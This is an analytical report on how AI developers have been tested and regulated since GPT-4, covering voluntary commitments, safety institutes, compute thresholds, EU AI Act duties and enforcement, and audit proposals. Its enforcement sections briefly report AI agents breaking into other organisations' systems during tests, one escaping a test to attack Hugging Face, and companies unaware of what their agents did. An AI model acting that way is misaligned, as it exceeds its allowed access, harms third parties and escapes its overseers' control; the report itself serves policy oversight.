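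These promises did not cover GPT-4 either. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that where the commitments mentioned particular systems, they applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which in July 2023 was GPT-4.

OpenAI has broadly kept its promise of outside testing for later models, as METR's work on GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol shows. But it had hired more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before making that promise, so the promise may not have changed what it did.

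Britain then set up a body to use the access it had been promised. Sunak had given £100 million to an expert taskforce, and in November 2023 he made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute, according to the government's press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Around the same time, at a summit at Bletchley Park, governments and companies agreed on a plan to test models before and after release. The plan gave governments a role in that testing, particularly for harms to national security, safety and society, according to a second release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and several others agreed to "deepen" the access they gave to future models, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

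Sunak said the public would no longer have to rely on companies "marking their own homework", according to The Independent. That would be true only if the companies had to hand over their models. The agreement turned out to be voluntary, although UKTN (2023) could not tell at the time whether it was binding.

### The dispute over access in 2024

In April 2024 Politico reported that the pledge had mostly failed. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with the British institute before release, and only Google DeepMind had. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then its most powerful model, without giving the institute time to test it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg of Meta told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops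 in every country, and that Meta mainly dealt with the American institute.

Politico relied partly on unnamed sources. Others close to the matter said privately that the report was wrong and that DeepMind was not the only company sharing unreleased models, but that confidentiality prevented them from saying more. Their account is hearsay and can't settle the question. The two sides were quite possibly describing different models or kinds of access.

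The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* describes a commitment by Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic to provide "pre-release access" to their latest models, which is firmer than Sunak's "early or priority access". If the firmer version is right, Anthropic broke the promise by releasing Claude 3 without a British test, but it may not have if Sunak's wording was all there was. This was hard to check because neither the companies nor the government had published the agreement.

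The companies gave more access later that year. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which was set up in the same month as Britain's. The two institutes then tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published reports on both. This work shows that outside testing before release was practicable, but it doesn't show what happened that spring.

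Neither institute gained a legal right to test models. Before coming to power in 2024, the Labour Party said it would make companies submit new models for independent tests, but a government update in September 2026 still listed no bill on frontier AI.

### GPT-4 and the two compute thresholds

Most lawmakers who want to regulate only the most powerful models have used training compute to identify them. A developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do.

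President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the federal government about their training runs, how they protected the weights, and the results of their red teaming. GPT-4's training used about 2 × 10^25 operations by the unofficial estimate, a fifth of the threshold, so OpenAI could have trained another model with the same amount of compute without reporting it. The Department of Commerce proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

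The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk". Developers of such models must also test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. By the same estimate, training GPT-4 took twice the threshold amount of compute.

The American conclusion is the safer of the two, because the leaked figures would have to be five times too low to bring GPT-4 up to 10^26. They would only have to be twice too high for the model to fall below 10^25. By the leaked figures, each token used about 280 billion parameters, counting both experts and the parts of the network that every token passes through. Training a model like that reaches 10^25 at about 6 trillion tokens:

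6 × 280 billion × 6 trillion ≈ 10^25

A leak put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, but only OpenAI knows the real number. The EU's AI Act addresses this by requiring developers to calculate their models' training compute and notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the Act's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users.

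A fixed threshold also covers less as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed to reach the same performance fell by two-thirds each year, a model as good as GPT-4 would take about 7 × 10^24 FLOP a year later, and the presumption would no longer apply to it. That may be acceptable if the aim is to regulate the most advanced models at any given time, but not if a model of GPT-4's ability is dangerous in itself.

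### What the AI Act requires and who receives it

Most of the AI Act's documentation duties, which took effect on 2 August 2025, apply to general-purpose models of any size. The Act requires different disclosures to regulators, companies that build products on the model, and the public. The table compares these requirements with what OpenAI published about GPT-4 in 2023.

| Fact | GPT-4 in 2023 | Regulators | Companies that build on the model | Public |
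|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and number of parameters | "Transformer", but no size | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types of input and output | Published | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training data | Broad categories only | Sources, selection, amount and checks for bias | Type, origin and selection, where applicable | A summary |
| Training method | Outline only | Methods, main design choices and reasons for them | No | No |
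| Training compute and time | Withheld | Yes | No | No |
| Hardware | A supercomputer built with Microsoft, but no chips | Only as part of the computing resources | No | No |
| Energy use | Not published | Known or estimated | No | No |
| Safety tests and red teaming | Partly published | Detailed account, for models with systemic risk | No | No |

A "no" means that the Act does not require the disclosure. A developer can always publish more, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's safety tests.

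The first column of duties covers nearly everything OpenAI withheld from its technical report. A developer must keep these documents up to date, but has to give them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, only when it asks. The office must protect trade secrets, so a rival would not see the documents. That greatly weakens OpenAI's argument that competition was a reason to withhold the details.

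A company that builds on the model gets less information, but some of it would help with the problem Ben Schmidt raised in 2023. For example, a firm that sells software to hospitals could use the developer's account of the training data to decide which languages to test. The hospital would have to get this information from the firm.

The public receives only the training summary. Under the Commission's template, providers name large public datasets, give broad ranges for the amount of data, and list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of text supplied. In some respects this goes further than the table of datasets OpenAI published for GPT-3, but it wouldn't show whether a particular exam question was in the data. As of March 2026, researchers had found no summary from OpenAI. The Commission could not penalise providers for omitting one until five months later.

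According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the developer of a model with public weights can avoid some of the documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk, but must still publish the summary.

OpenAI will probably never have to produce these documents for the original GPT-4. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and OpenAI shut down its last 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 in October 2026.

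### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission had to wait a year before it could enforce the duties, and in May 2026 it could still only make requests. Its officials were then preparing to visit San Francisco to ask Anthropic about a powerful new model, Mythos, and to request that the company make it available in the EU, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

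Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. For an evaluation, it can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or by "further appropriate technical means", including source code. In principle, this could lead to some of the white-box access that auditors have wanted.

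So far the Commission has mostly sent questions. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, dates the first formal requests to 24 August and writes that supervision had been very cooperative until then. More than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, received requests, but the Commission did not name the companies. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

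In October the Commission turned to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Relaying the Euronews report without having verified it, Constantin (2026) wrote in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient.

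#### Whether the law covers models in testing

Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power over these incidents, because the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they begin to apply if a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

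A practical argument for the official's reading is that a company should not avoid responsibility for a break-in by calling it a test. But that reading lets the Commission act only after something has gone wrong. If the lawyers are right, a developer could also refuse to answer questions about versions it never sells. GPT-4-early was such a version, and outsiders needed it to check what OpenAI's safety training had achieved. A court may have to decide, because nobody has yet tested the exemption in a case like this.

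#### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November and December

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports her explanation that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

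Someone could have found out what the agents did by reading the records, so that problem wasn't quite intrinsic opacity. It wasn't quite corporate secrecy either, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed.

By 4 December the Commission was planning to open proceedings against both companies, possibly before the end of the month, according to Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek summary of a Bloomberg report. If it does, OpenAI could for the first time face a penalty under the AI Act for how it handled a model. The proceedings would concern security and the control of agents, and would not by themselves make public any of the facts missing from the GPT-4 report.

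### American measures in 2026

After the executive order was revoked, the United States had no general federal duty to report on powerful models. On 24 September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that the bill proposes penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, so a year-long violation could cost about $91 million. The penalties would apply only if Congress passed the bill.

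Five days later Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It is more specific than the 2023 commitments, which did not name any kind of auditor, but gives outsiders no legal remedy if an auditor is too lenient.

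State legislators have tried to give audits a firmer basis. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, makes large developers publish their safety plans and describe how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. It applies only to models above 10^26 FLOP, so GPT-4 would fall outside it. Three other measures deal with the auditors more directly:

- SB 315 in Illinois concerns independent audits of AI developers.
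- SB 813 in California, as introduced in 2025, would let the state approve private bodies to certify models. A developer with a certificate would gain a defence in some lawsuits.
- AB 1405 in California would set up a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

SB 813 gives developers a reason to seek an audit, but it could also lead certifying bodies to compete for customers by being lenient. AB 1405 might discourage this if a bad auditor could be removed from the register. Neither bill addresses the problem ARC had in 2023, when OpenAI gave it early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one. An audit law has to specify which version the auditor tests and what access it gets, or the auditor may in good faith certify a different version from the one people use.

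### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that month that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedding evaluators in a company could solve some problems that visiting evaluators have. METR and Redwood Research had only six days at OpenAI's offices in August, and only after an attack. An embedded evaluator could watch training as it happened, ask for a test before release, and notice if the company's public account left something out. But they might also come to depend on the company or begin to see things as its staff do. Resident inspectors at banks have had similar problems, so some regulators rotate them between banks.

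The value of the pledges depends on terms that neither chief executive's promise settles, especially whether the evaluators can publish without permission and who can dismiss them. By early December Anthropic had introduced a 14-day wait before using new models and postponed training its next one by six weeks, according to Nakanune.ru's *ЕС призвал заключить глобальное соглашение по ИИ* (2026). These delays are a significant disadvantage for a company with competitors, but Anthropic can impose them on itself without giving outside evaluators access.

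By then Amodei was also calling for compulsory measures, including risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days after training to check that a new model is safe. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports that Hungary had given other EU governments a paper proposing to make independent evaluators compulsory in leading AI laboratories. On 1 December several EU ministers called for an international agreement on AI safety but had not adopted Hungary's proposal.

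### Whether telling a regulator is enough

Critics in 2023 wanted OpenAI to publish facts about GPT-4 that any scientist could use. The AI Act would give most of those facts to officials, who would have to keep them confidential. There are three strong arguments that this confidential disclosure is enough.

First, a regulator can demand more than a company would publish. OpenAI could reasonably refuse to publish its full list of data sources, but it has much less reason to withhold the list from an official who is bound to secrecy. Second, the Commission can fine a developer for giving false or misleading answers, whereas nobody could fine OpenAI for a misleading sentence in the GPT-4 report. Third, drug regulation already works this way. Drug companies give regulators manufacturing details that competitors never see, and patients benefit from the inspection without seeing those details themselves.

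Confidential disclosure does little to address Anna Rogers's complaint that GPT-4 is a bad baseline for science, though. If the facts about its training are held confidentially in Brussels, neither scientists nor the reviewers of their papers can use them.

A regulator also has limited staff and a list of legal duties to check, while outside researchers can follow any suspicion. Horace He was not enforcing a law when he tested GPT-4 on twenty programming problems, and no rule would have told an official to check whether OpenAI's best-rated neuron explanations held up on new sentences. Officials themselves depend on people outside the confidential system. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

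The drug comparison also supports secrecy less than it first appears to. Regulators keep manufacturing details confidential, but they publish much of the evidence on whether a drug works, and independent doctors can run new trials on the same product for years. OpenAI has withdrawn the GPT-4 snapshots that researchers would need to run new tests on the same model.

Confidential disclosure largely meets the demands of people who wanted someone to hold OpenAI to account, but it does little for scientists who wanted to do research on its model. Regulators could help those scientists by publishing findings without releasing the documents behind them. For example, the Commission could appoint experts to search a model's training data for well-known test questions and announce how many they found.
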